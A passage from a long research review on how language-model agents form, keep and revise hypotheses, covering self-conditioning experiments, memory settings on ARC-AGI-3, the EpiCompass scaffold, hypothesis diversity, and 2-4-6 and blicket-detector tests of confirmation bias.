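Experiments that change the early text and measure the effect are better evidence for self-conditioning. JafariRaviz and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which starting a model's answer with the first few tokens of an incorrect attempt could significantly reduce its accuracy.

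Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, ran a similar test with gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. The whole maze was visible to the model. They took the prompt for one position, added the beginning of the model's reasoning about another position where it had chosen a different move, and forced an immediate choice. The model gave the move that matched the copied reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, whether they had copied 10%, 50% or 90% of that reasoning. The move it had originally chosen for the position in the prompt got only 13% to 17%.

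This supports the idea that early text steers later choices, but other measurements from the same maze are evidence against a single initial hypothesis deciding the outcome, because the model committed to a move gradually. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its normal reasoning to see which move it favoured. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move it would eventually make had an average probability of 35%, compared with 25% for an even split among four moves. The favourite changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The chance of a change between one interruption and the next fell from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last.

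The model's favourite move was also easy to change from outside. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the second choice wasn't the move the model would eventually make, the model switched every time if its favourite had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the favourite in only 9.6% of cases. The model's dependence on earlier text lets an early mistake spread, but it also means a single contrary sentence can displace that mistake.

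For an agent exploring an unknown environment, much then depends on whether such a sentence gets into its reasoning, for example because the agent writes down that a prediction failed. The maze experiment cannot show how often this happens, because it tracked the choice of a single move rather than a theory about the rules, and the model began every decision without a record of earlier ones.

### What the agent carries between turns

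In a long game, the harness determines which earlier text the model can build on. OpenAI tested two settings in July 2026 that change this. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning after each action, and compaction summarises old history instead of deleting it. Together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

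According to OpenAI, the official harness made the model work out the game again at every action. Once the model could see its earlier reasoning, it thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI did not publish scores for each setting on its own, so the effect of retained reasoning alone is unknown.

Forgetting can look like lock-in. An agent may test a theory, see it fail, lose the reasoning in which it rejected the theory, and propose it again a few moves later. Or its notes may include a conclusion, such as that a click teleports the character, but not the doubts the agent had about it. In both cases the agent needs better memory, but a replay would show it returning to a wrong idea despite the evidence.

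Retaining the language model's earlier reasoning nearly tripled the score. If the commitment model were the main explanation, the score should have fallen, because the language model had more of its own earlier text to stay consistent with. In these games, any harm from building on old reasoning was smaller than the benefit of keeping it.

OpenAI measured scores but did not count how often the model kept a refuted theory, so it is unclear how much of the apparent lock-in came from lost reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, so poor memory was probably not its only problem.

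The answer may also differ between companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they are general-purpose and available to every customer. It also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If ARC Prize did, lost reasoning may explain more of GPT-5.5's drifting from one theory to the next than of Opus 4.7's attachment to its click theory in KA59.

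For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Any lock-in that held GPT-6 Astra back under the Standard harness almost disappeared when the harness preserved more of its context, so memory accounts for nearly all of this model's shortfall on these games. Preserving private reasoning seems to explain only part of the improvement. In the top row, where reasoning effort was set to none, the model presumably had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the scores still differed by more than 60 points. Much of the improvement may come from the fuller record of the game that compaction maintains.

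Better memory doesn't solve every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its reasoning throughout DiG-bench and still lost most of the games when it had to find the rules itself.

### Looking for commitment inside the model

Mehta and Datta looked for signs of settling in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. The questions in their experiment with Llama-3.1-70B, described earlier, came from HotpotQA, a standard set in which many answers require combining facts from several articles. At the end of each step, Mehta and Datta recorded the hidden state, which has 8,192 numbers per layer, and compared every pair of runs on the same question by cosine similarity:

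Sim = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Mehta and Datta call this kind of convergence "representational commitment". They compared it with how much the ten runs varied in length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean.

At step 4, in a middle layer, the correlation was −0.35 across the 94 questions with enough data. Questions on which the hidden states were more alike tended to have runs of more similar length, and similarity accounted for about 12% of the variation. Mehta and Datta searched 55 combinations of step and layer to find this result, but it holds after correcting for that search. They also found negative correlations in two other models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium. The correlation was much stronger, at −0.83, when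 Llama answered yes-or-no questions from another set, StrategyQA.

Shared evidence explains much of the link. If most of the ten runs happen to retrieve the same article, the model processes nearly the same text in each, so its hidden states will be similar. Those runs will probably also need a similar number of further steps. Both similarities can arise without the model having committed to anything. Mehta and Datta found that the overlap in retrieved text between runs predicted variation in run length better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once they controlled for this overlap, the correlation for hidden states was 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero.

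The link was also absent on the hard HotpotQA questions, which need at least two rounds of retrieval. The correlation there was −0.02, compared with −0.57 on the easy questions. The hard questions are more like exploring an unknown environment, because the agent has to use one finding to decide where to look next.

Even where the link holds, similarity reflects how stable the answers are, not whether they are correct. Ten runs can converge because the evidence is clear or because they share a misconception, and similarity was about as high on questions the agent got consistently wrong as on those it got consistently right. That comparison is weak, however, because it relied on strict answer matching, which put 21 questions in the consistently wrong group. In a later experiment with more lenient matching, the standard agent was consistently wrong on only four of the 100 questions, so some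 of the 21 may have been correct answers in different words. The method also compares separate runs, so it cannot detect when a single run ignores a correction.

Mehta and Datta used the hidden states to build a monitor that predicts, from partial runs, whether a question's full runs will be stable or variable. With three runs per question, its AUROC was 0.81, meaning it had an 81% chance of ranking a randomly chosen stable question above a randomly chosen variable one. Guessing would give 0.5. With ten runs the AUROC reached 0.97, but on an easier version of the task that leaves out the middle 60% of questions. The same feature scored 0.73 on all the questions. Since overlap in the retrieved text was the better predictor, a monitor that compared only this text might do as well without access to hidden states.

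Mehta and Datta then tried to increase the agent's commitment directly. After step 3, they told it to state a strategy and follow it, adding, "Do not change strategies or start over." They compared this agent with the standard agent and with one that received a neutral text of about the same length.

| Condition | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
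| Neutral text | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Commitment prompt | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The commitment prompt reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text and by 15% compared with the standard agent, but the 15% reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve. The neutral text made the hidden states more similar, even though the runs became, if anything, more variable. Similarity can therefore rise simply because the runs share more text.

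The standard agent consistently got four questions wrong and 89 right. Under the commitment prompt, all four stayed wrong and 88 of the 89 stayed right. Telling the agent not to change course did little visible harm, perhaps because few of these questions required a change after step 3. All of these experiments used question answering and open models from 2024. In a game like KA59, where a theory that worked on level 1 fails on level 2, the same instruction would probably do much more harm.

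## Keeping several explanations in play

An agent with only one explanation cannot choose an experiment that would test it against a rival, because it has no other prediction to compare. The most direct remedy is to have the agent produce several explanations and keep each one until the evidence rules it out. So far, the gains seem to come more from keeping the explanations than from producing them.

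### An old idea and an early language-model version

The geologist T. C. Chamberlin, in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), described how a premature explanation turns into a tentative theory, then an adopted one, and finally a "ruling theory" that controls which facts the investigator looks for. He advised investigators to propose every reasonable explanation at the start and develop them all without favouring any, because even a working hypothesis, held tentatively, easily becomes a ruling theory.

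Chamberlin attributed lock-in to the investigator's affection for a theory, which may not apply to language models. He also argued that each hypothesis suggests its own tests, so someone working on several will check facts that a single hypothesis would leave out, and this reason does apply to models. He acknowledged the drawback that nobody can put more than one line of thought into words at a time. A language model has the same limitation, and it writes its second explanation with the first already in its context.

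One way to get several explanations from a model is to sample many answers to the same prompt. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-4 on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a transformation of coloured grids from a few examples. For each puzzle, GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in plain language, condensed them into eight, and wrote eight Python programs for each. The pipeline ran every program on the examples, and GPT-4 had up to three rounds to revise the ones that failed. This method solved 30% of 100 puzzles, compared with 17% when GPT-4 answered directly and 23% when it wrote 64 programs without first stating hypotheses.

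Running the programs was a very good way to filter them. Wang and colleagues found only one program that reproduced all the examples and then failed on the test. Generating hypotheses was the weaker step, as human annotators found a correct one among the 64 for only 49 of the 100 puzzles. A better way of choosing could hardly have helped with the other 51, although GPT-4 solved two of them anyway.

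*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) is more positive and calls language models "phenomenal hypothesis proposers" when an interpreter filters their proposals. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of puzzle. Wang and colleagues got reasonable hypotheses from just 16 samples on a one-dimensional version of ARC.

### EpiCompass, step by step

The examples in these puzzles are fixed, so the solver never has to decide what to try next. EpiCompass, released by Yu and colleagues in November 2026 as a scaffold around an existing model, applies the same idea to an agent that runs its own experiments. The agent investigates a hidden law on a limited budget, and at each step it either runs an experiment or proposes a hypothesis.

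EpiCompass stores the hypotheses in an "epistemic tree". A hypothesis that builds on an earlier one becomes its child, and the link between them records which conflicts the child resolves and which observations it no longer explains. After every experiment or proposal, EpiCompass replays the hypotheses on all the experiments so far and labels each hypothesis-experiment pair "support", "conflict" or "neutral".

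Suppose a force is inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5, and the agent starts with the familiar inverse-square law. It measures a force of 8 at distance 1 and a force of 1 at distance 4. The inverse-square law, fitted to the first measurement, predicts 0.5 for the second, so that experiment gets the label "conflict". A child hypothesis with an exponent of 1.5 fits both measurements, and the link records that the child resolves the conflict at distance 4.

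The model then reads the labels and prediction errors and assigns each hypothesis a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. It is instructed to penalise bad misses and to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit about equally well. The model estimates the probabilities directly rather than calculating them with Bayes' rule. The hypothesis with the highest probability becomes the main one.

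Making the shares add up to 1 treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive. Chamberlin thought one of the chief merits of his method was that it encourages explanations with several causes. For example, he attributed the basins of the Great Lakes to river valleys, glaciers and a sinking crust together. In EpiCompass, a combined explanation has to be added to the tree as a separate hypothesis.

EpiCompass also gives the agent a list of open directions, drawn from its own record:

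- experiments that none of its hypotheses explains
- inputs it has never varied, or has tried at only two values
- pairs of hypotheses that agree on every experiment so far

In the force example, the list would include the masses if the agent had kept them constant. The agent can use the list to see that two hypotheses need to be distinguished, but EpiCompass does not calculate which experiment would distinguish them best.

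When the agent decides to propose a hypothesis, EpiCompass samples K = 4 candidates and has the same model choose one. The model is instructed to choose the candidate that "most opens a promising new direction" while remaining compatible with the evidence, and not the one it thinks is true. This should help an agent that keeps refining a single idea. But a preference for new directions could harm a model that already has trouble settling on a hypothesis, as GPT-5.5 did.

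As a last check, EpiCompass shows the agent the whole tree the first time it submits an answer. The agent can then revise the answer, run more experiments or resubmit the same answer. The next submission is final.

The tree is often very small. Only the chosen candidate enters it, so four samples add one hypothesis. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent averaged 1.5 rounds of proposing hypotheses on one benchmark and 1.9 on another. ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and acting that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, averaged at most 1.2 rounds on these benchmarks. If each round added one hypothesis, a typical tree held one or two, too few to be the family of hypotheses Chamberlin had in mind. When a tree holds only one hypothesis, that hypothesis gets a belief of 1 however badly it fits, so the agent could detect a poor fit only from the conflict labels and the open directions.

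### Results against three baselines

Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass on three benchmarks. In NewtonBench, the agent must recover altered versions of physical laws, which may be part of a larger system of equations. In DiscoverPhysics, it works out the laws of motion of simulated worlds from noisy trajectories. In ActiveSciBench-Chem, it finds the rate law of an enzyme reaction, starting with a list of the possible mechanism families.

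Besides ReAct, the baselines were Popper, which tries to falsify the agent's current hypothesis before submission, and a version of Hypothesis Search that samples four candidates at each proposal and has the model pick the most promising. The original Hypothesis Search pipeline ran programs on the examples instead of relying on the model's judgement, so this baseline is not a full test of it.

| Benchmark and model | ReAct | Hypothesis Search | Popper | EpiCompass |
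|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NewtonBench (laws recovered)** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 49.9% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 40.3% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| **DiscoverPhysics (trajectory error, lower is better)** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.46 | 34.69 | 17.26 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.121 | 0.074 | 0.120 | 0.012 |
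| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 117.76 | 33.91 | 6.32 | 0.376 |
| **ActiveSciBench-Chem (accurate laws)** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2% | 61.7% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7% | 80.2% | 70.4% | 90.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1% | 70.4% | 67.9% | 85.2% |

EpiCompass did best in all nine rows. The NewtonBench results are the most convincing because each method was run 648 to 972 times with each model and EpiCompass beat the best baseline by 5 to 9 points. Even there, it recovered only 11% to 18% of the hardest laws in the most complex systems.

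Some of the other margins are small. On ActiveSciBench-Chem's 81 tasks, the lead over ReAct is two tasks with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the lead over Popper is three with Flash-Lite. With Muse-Glimmer-30B, the lead over the best baseline is twelve tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The large ratios on DiscoverPhysics need careful interpretation. An agent that always predicted the average position would have an error of about 1, so Flash-Lite's 1.42 is still a failure. Submissions that don't run receive a large fixed error, so part of the improvement could come from having fewer of them.

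A run on DiscoverPhysics passes only if the error is below 0.1 and the written explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass and Popper each passed 5 of 33 runs. EpiCompass's passes came from four of the eleven worlds, and Popper's came from two. With each of the other two models, EpiCompass passed one run and the baselines passed none.

The baselines also match or beat EpiCompass on some secondary measures. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, ReAct had the best explanation score on DiscoverPhysics (0.539 against 0.506) and a slightly lower prediction error on ActiveSciBench-Chem. On NewtonBench with Flash-Lite, Popper tied with EpiCompass on the easiest plain equations and was about two points ahead in two other categories. With Muse-Glimmer-30B, Hypothesis Search beat EpiCompass by 5.6 points on medium-difficulty laws in simple systems.

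Sampling four ideas and picking one did little on its own. Hypothesis Search did this with the same number of candidates as EpiCompass, but without the tree, belief shares or final check. It beat ReAct by only 0.5 to 3.3 points on NewtonBench, and it did worse than ReAct with two of the three models on ActiveSciBench-Chem.

### What each part contributes

Yu and colleagues varied the number of candidates K from 1 to 16 with Flash-Lite. On ActiveSciBench-Chem, accuracy was 74.1% with one or two candidates and 79.0% with four, and changed little beyond that. ReAct scored 64.2%, so a single candidate, which gave the model no alternatives to choose between, produced about two-thirds of the gain over ReAct seen with four.

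They also removed the components one after another, again with Flash-Lite:

| Version | NewtonBench | DiscoverPhysics error | ActiveSciBench-Chem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EpiCompass | 60.9% | 1.42 | 79.0% |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 1.39 | 67.9% |
| Also without the final check | 54.6% | 4.32 | 64.2% |
| Also without candidate sampling and selection | 47.8% | 25.46 | 64.2% |

This ablation is cumulative. It removes components one after another without restoring any, so the drop at each step depends on the order of removal. The table covers four of the eight possible combinations of the three components. It omits, for example, sampling with belief updates but no final check, and the final check alone.

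The chemistry column shows why this matters. Removing candidate sampling last made no difference there, which suggests that sampling is useless. But in the full system, going from one candidate to four raised accuracy by almost five points. Sampling may help only when the agent also tracks how its hypotheses are doing. If Yu and colleagues had removed sampling first, it would probably have received some of the credit that now goes to belief updates. (Five points is only four tasks, so this could also be noise.)

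The last row has the same scores as ReAct on DiscoverPhysics and ActiveSciBench-Chem, so the stripped system is presumably ReAct. On NewtonBench, it scored 47.8% and ReAct scored 46.6%. If these are two sets of runs of the same agent, a difference of about one point on NewtonBench means very little.

Removing belief updates raised accuracy on NewtonBench's plain equations from 78.4% to 82.4% but lowered it in complex systems from 36.4% to 27.8%. Updating beliefs may only be worthwhile when the first guess is likely to be wrong.

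Part of the benefit may come from stopping later. On DiscoverPhysics with Flash-Lite, ReAct submitted after 5.5 rounds on average, although it could run 16 rounds of experiments. EpiCompass took 7.7 rounds and used most of the extra rounds for experiments. An agent that only had to wait before submitting might improve somewhat too, but the ablation did not include such an agent as a control.

### Which errors became rarer

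Before building EpiCompass, Yu and colleagues sorted ReAct's failed runs with Flash-Lite into the four error types described earlier. On NewtonBench, the most common failure was a claim that the agent's own data did not support. On ActiveSciBench-Chem, the most common was exploring too narrowly, even though the agent had a list of possible mechanism families. About a quarter of the failures on both benchmarks were cognitive errors, meaning failures to revise.

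They then compared ReAct and EpiCompass on 243 NewtonBench runs, counting errors as a share of all runs, including successful ones:

| Error type | ReAct | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding (unsupported claims) | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Exploration (too narrow a range) | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Cognitive (failure to revise) | 15.7% | 9.5% |

The number of runs in which the agent failed to revise a belief fell from 38 to 23, while the number in which it explored too narrowly fell from 41 to 36. A drop of five runs in 243 could easily be chance. The clearest improvement was therefore in giving up beliefs that the evidence contradicted. The part of EpiCompass meant to widen the search had little visible effect on how often the search was too narrow.

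This comparison may understate how much EpiCompass can help exploration, because Yu and colleagues ran it only on NewtonBench. Narrow exploration was the bigger problem on ActiveSciBench-Chem. There, the agent has a list of families to work through, so a reminder of untried directions should be easier to act on.

### Why more samples may not mean more ideas

Sampling widens the search only if the samples differ, and they often don't. In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write hypotheses about hidden rules that transform lists of numbers. They counted two hypotheses as the same if their programs gave the same outputs. On the tasks the model failed, four samples contained an average of 1.79 different hypotheses, and 32 samples contained 7.89. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, helped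 up to a point, but beyond that the hypotheses got worse.

Lee and colleagues got better results by asking the model to list different concepts, such as arithmetic or counting, and then to propose one hypothesis based on each. With eight hypotheses per task, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy over four datasets rose from 39.2% to 43.7%. The model's dependence on its own earlier text is useful here, because it rarely repeats an item already on the list.

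A short calculation in Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, shows how slowly extra samples can pay off. If the model produces a particular hypothesis with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a hypothesis has p = 5%, the chance of sampling it at least once is 19% with four samples and 56% with sixteen. With p = 0.1%, the chance is only 1.6% even with sixteen samples. If p is zero, no number of samples will help. EpiCompass may have gained so little beyond K = 4 because the model finds the right law either within a few tries or hardly ever.

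Chen and colleagues built problems for which they could list every hypothesis that fit the data, then counted how many a model found. When 160 causal graphs fit the data, all of GPT-5's proposals were valid, but they covered only 71% of the possibilities. Logical rules were harder. In one comparison of seven models from 2024 and 2025, none found a single valid rule with more than three operators. Tripling the number of samples changed coverage by between −9.9 and +1.8 points in the three models tested.

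Asking for hypotheses at each level of complexity in turn worked better on complex rules. Four of the seven models then found some of them, with Grok-4 finding the most at 17%, though GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer rules overall. An agent's hypotheses need to include the true one, not every valid one. But the agent cannot know which is true before it runs the experiments, and a model that favours simple rules will tend to miss a complicated one however often it samples.

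### When the true rule is not on the list

The agent may also be considering the wrong kind of rule. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, studied this with a "blicket detector", a machine from child psychology that lights up when the right objects are on it. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about two possible kinds of rule, one where any of the right objects is enough and one where the machine needs a combination. In one condition, the rule changed partway through, which neither option allows for.

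Alderete and colleagues' scaffold includes monitors that check for signs that the agent is missing a possibility. After at least ten steps, a smaller model rates from 0 to 10 how much it looks as though the agent found a rule that worked for a while and then stopped working. If the score is 6 or higher, the scaffold tells the agent that the rule appears to have changed and adds a stage for investigating the change. Alderete and colleagues report that the monitors kept agents from committing to the outdated rule. However, 94% of the gain in accuracy came from another part of the scaffold, a fixed sequence of stages for exploring, combining, reflecting and verifying.

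The monitors can add only possibilities that their designers thought of. The designers had anticipated the changed rule, although it was missing from the agent's list. They had also written monitors for rules that depend on the order of the objects and for rules that work only some of the time, but the scaffold gave no reliable benefit in those two conditions.

Choosing between rivals seems much easier than thinking of them, as GPT-6 Astra's results with the altered laws in SciGame also suggest.

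### Rivals in memory and in games

An agent with several competing hypotheses must also keep them when its harness shortens the history. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to store them as lists of numbers instead of text. One list holds what the agent has observed, and several others hold competing hypotheses with weights, such as whether a laptop is on the bed, in the drawer or on the shelf. Each hypothesis predicts the result of the next action, and the memory is updated according to which predictions were better.

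On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the full system completed 92.5% of tasks within 30 actions, compared with 86.0% for a version trained without the competing hypotheses. The full system also never repeated an action that had just failed, whereas such retries made up 20% of the actions of an earlier system that kept a text summary. These results support keeping competing hypotheses in memory, but Ding and colleagues' hypotheses are about where things are, not how the environment works. Their training also used the true facts from the simulator, which nobody would have for a truly unfamiliar environment.

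For ARC-AGI-3, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) suggests having several agents build their own models of a game while only one of them may act in it. A controller would then choose the most general model. This suits the benchmark's scoring, since thinking uses no actions, and it prevents one agent's first guess from influencing the others. EpiCompass's final check would be harder to transfer to games, where the agent never submits an explanation, though the check might be run at the end of each level instead. Agents that run on the same language model would still draw their guesses from the same distribution, so several of them could easily start with the same wrong idea.

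## Tests that cannot prove the explanation wrong

An agent choosing between two explanations cannot learn which is right from tests where both predict the same result. It can use its whole budget on such tests and see every prediction come true. Psychologists have studied this mistake in people since 1960, and researchers now run similar experiments on language models.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, the psychologist Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

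Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Suppose a student thinks the rule is "increasing by two" and tries 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit Wason's rule, as would any other set that increases by two. A set such as 2, 4, 7 would expose the mistake, because it fits the rule when the student expects it not to.

Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. The 22 had tried 3.7 sets on average, compared with eight for the six who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no sets that conflicted with a reason they had already written down, and 18 announced a rule that included the idea behind their first set.

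Some students held on to a rule after Wason told them it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set of numbers a student tried still fitted the rejected rule, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

The students had a written record of every set and its result, so poor memory cannot explain their mistakes. Similarly, a harness that keeps an agent's full history will not help if the agent never ran a test that could have contradicted its hypothesis.

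A test outside the hypothesis can also fail to refute it. Wason points out that the set 6, 4, 2 cannot refute "increasing by two", because the answer is no under both that hypothesis and the correct rule.

### Which tests can refute which hypotheses

A positive test tries a case that should fit the rule if the current hypothesis is correct, and a negative test tries one that should not. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that people mostly run positive tests, and that this habit differs from wanting to be proved right. Whether a positive test can refute a hypothesis H depends on how the cases H covers relate to those covered by the true rule R.

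The table keeps H as "increasing by two" and changes R:

| Relation | Example of R | Can a positive test refute H? | Can a negative test refute H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is too narrow | Increasing numbers | No | Yes, with 2, 4, 7 |
| H is too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Yes, with 1, 3, 5 | No |
| H and R partly overlap | Three even numbers | Yes, with 1, 3, 5 | Yes, with 4, 6, 2 |
| H and R share no cases | Decreasing numbers | Yes, with any set | Yes, with 9, 5, 1 |
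| H is correct | Increasing by two | No | No |

Wason chose his example so that most first guesses would be too narrow. Hypotheses that are too narrow are the only wrong ones that positive tests can never refute. If H had been too broad, a student who ran only negative tests would have gone wrong instead. The fourth row cannot occur in his task, because 2, 4, 6 fits both the hypothesis and the rule. It can occur in a game, where an agent may form a theory of how to win before it has seen a win.

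Positive tests are often the better choice when few cases fit the rule. Suppose that ten of the 4,096 cells on an ARC-AGI-3 screen respond to a click, and the agent's hypothesis predicts ten cells, only five of which are correct. Clicking one of the predicted cells has a 50% chance of exposing the error, while clicking a random cell from the rest has about a one in 800 chance. Klayman and Ha conclude that positive testing is a good general habit but leads to errors in particular situations.

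Positive tests could also have refuted Claude Opus 4.7's click theory in KA59, so more negative tests would not have been the obvious remedy there.

Klayman and Ha also describe a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues that used Wason's rule, but in which the experimenter called each set "DAX" (increasing) or "MED" (everything else) instead of answering yes or no. People did much better, even though they ran fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and ran positive tests of both. A set they expected to be MED was also one they expected not to be DAX. A second hypothesis can therefore lead people to the necessary test even when they aren't trying to refute the first.

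### How agreement becomes false confidence

The effect of a result on two rival hypotheses depends on how strongly each predicted it:

new odds = old odds × P(result | H) / P(result | rival)

Suppose an agent considers H and its rival equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. It runs five tests, and both hypotheses predict every result with certainty. The ratio of the two predicted probabilities is 1 each time, so the odds should stay at 1 to 1.

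Now suppose the agent counts each success as 2 to 1 support for H. After five tests its odds are 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which is a confidence of 97%. It might make this mistake by assuming that each success was certain if H is true and had a 50% chance otherwise, which gives 1/0.5 = 2. That ratio would be correct if the rival explanation gave each success only a 50% chance. The five successes may therefore be good evidence against some other explanation, but not against a rival that also predicted them.

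The false confidence also weakens the agent's response to later evidence. If the agent finally runs a discriminating experiment and the result is four times as likely under the rival as under H, the odds should now be 4 to 1 against H, but the agent still puts them at 8 to 1 in favour. It would need three such results in all to prefer the rival.

### The 2-4-6 task for language models

Language models have very likely seen the 2-4-6 task in training, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with categories of things. The player sees three items, such as a thermoreceptor, a lateral line and a third eye, and has to find the hidden category, in this case "body part". The items all come from a narrower category, here sense organs, so the obvious first guess is too narrow.

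On each turn, the player can guess the category or test three new items, stating its current hypothesis and reasons. A separate copy of the same model, which is given the category, reports whether all three items belong to it. The game ends after a correct guess or 20 turns.

In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat began with the hypothesis that the category was specialised sense organs and tested more sense organs, all of which fitted. On turn 4 it guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong. On turn 6 it tried heart, kidney and lung, which would not fit if the category were sensory structures. All three fitted, and it guessed the category correctly on the next turn.

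Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, at 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 68%, while GPT-5-Nano won only 12%. DeepSeek-V3.1 won 41%, the most of any model without extended reasoning. Models with a larger share of positive tests generally won fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.779 between that share and the success rate. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 82% of Llama-4-Maverick's.

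The same pattern appeared within models. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat won, about 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in the games it lost. Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between the language models and for mistakes by the copy that gave the answers. Its coefficients imply that a typical language model would win about 88% of games in which it ran no positive tests and about 10% of games in which it ran only positive tests.

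These figures probably overstate how much a change of testing habits would help, because the statistical model does not control for category. "Artifact" was by far the hardest category, and the models also ran the highest share of positive tests there. A hard category may make a game harder to win and also make negative tests harder to think of.

Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini label how the player's hypothesis related to the true category at every test. Almost every player's hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns. They also counted how often a test refuted the player's current hypothesis. The rate ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, and it tended to be lower for players with a larger share of positive tests (correlation −0.937).

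The correlation is so strong partly because the games start the player on a narrow hypothesis that only negative tests can refute. FalsifyBench is good evidence that many models fail to run negative tests when they need them. It does not show that negative testing is better in general, and games that start the player on an overly broad hypothesis could reverse the ranking.

Even in these games, negative tests were not enough. GPT-5.2-Chat lost a game that began with a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, where the category was "artifact", even though nine of its 14 tests were negative. Capacitors refuted its idea about coils, and gears refuted its idea about electrical parts. By turn 10 it had seen that rocks, trees and rivers did not fit, and "man-made objects" would have explained every answer so far. It never guessed that. Instead, it guessed "contains the letter 'o'" because chair, car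 and computer had fitted, although only "computer" contains an "o".

In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat had at least one hypothesis about letters, syllables or other features of the words. It had ruled out its wrong hypotheses with good tests but had trouble replacing them with the right one. This is closer to GPT-5.5's drifting between ideas in ARC-AGI-3 than to lock-in.

### "Or" rules and "and" rules

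The blicket detector, a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it, tests the same skill but requires the agent to act. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a text game. The agent puts objects on the machine or takes them off, one at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then says which ones are blickets. Two of the four or eight objects are blickets, and either one lights the machine under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires both.

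With eight objects there are 2⁸ possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 512 hypotheses. GX-Chen and colleagues report what fraction of these each agent had ruled out by the end. Converted to the average number still standing, their figures are:

| Agent | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal experimenter | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |
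| Random actions | 30 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 104 |

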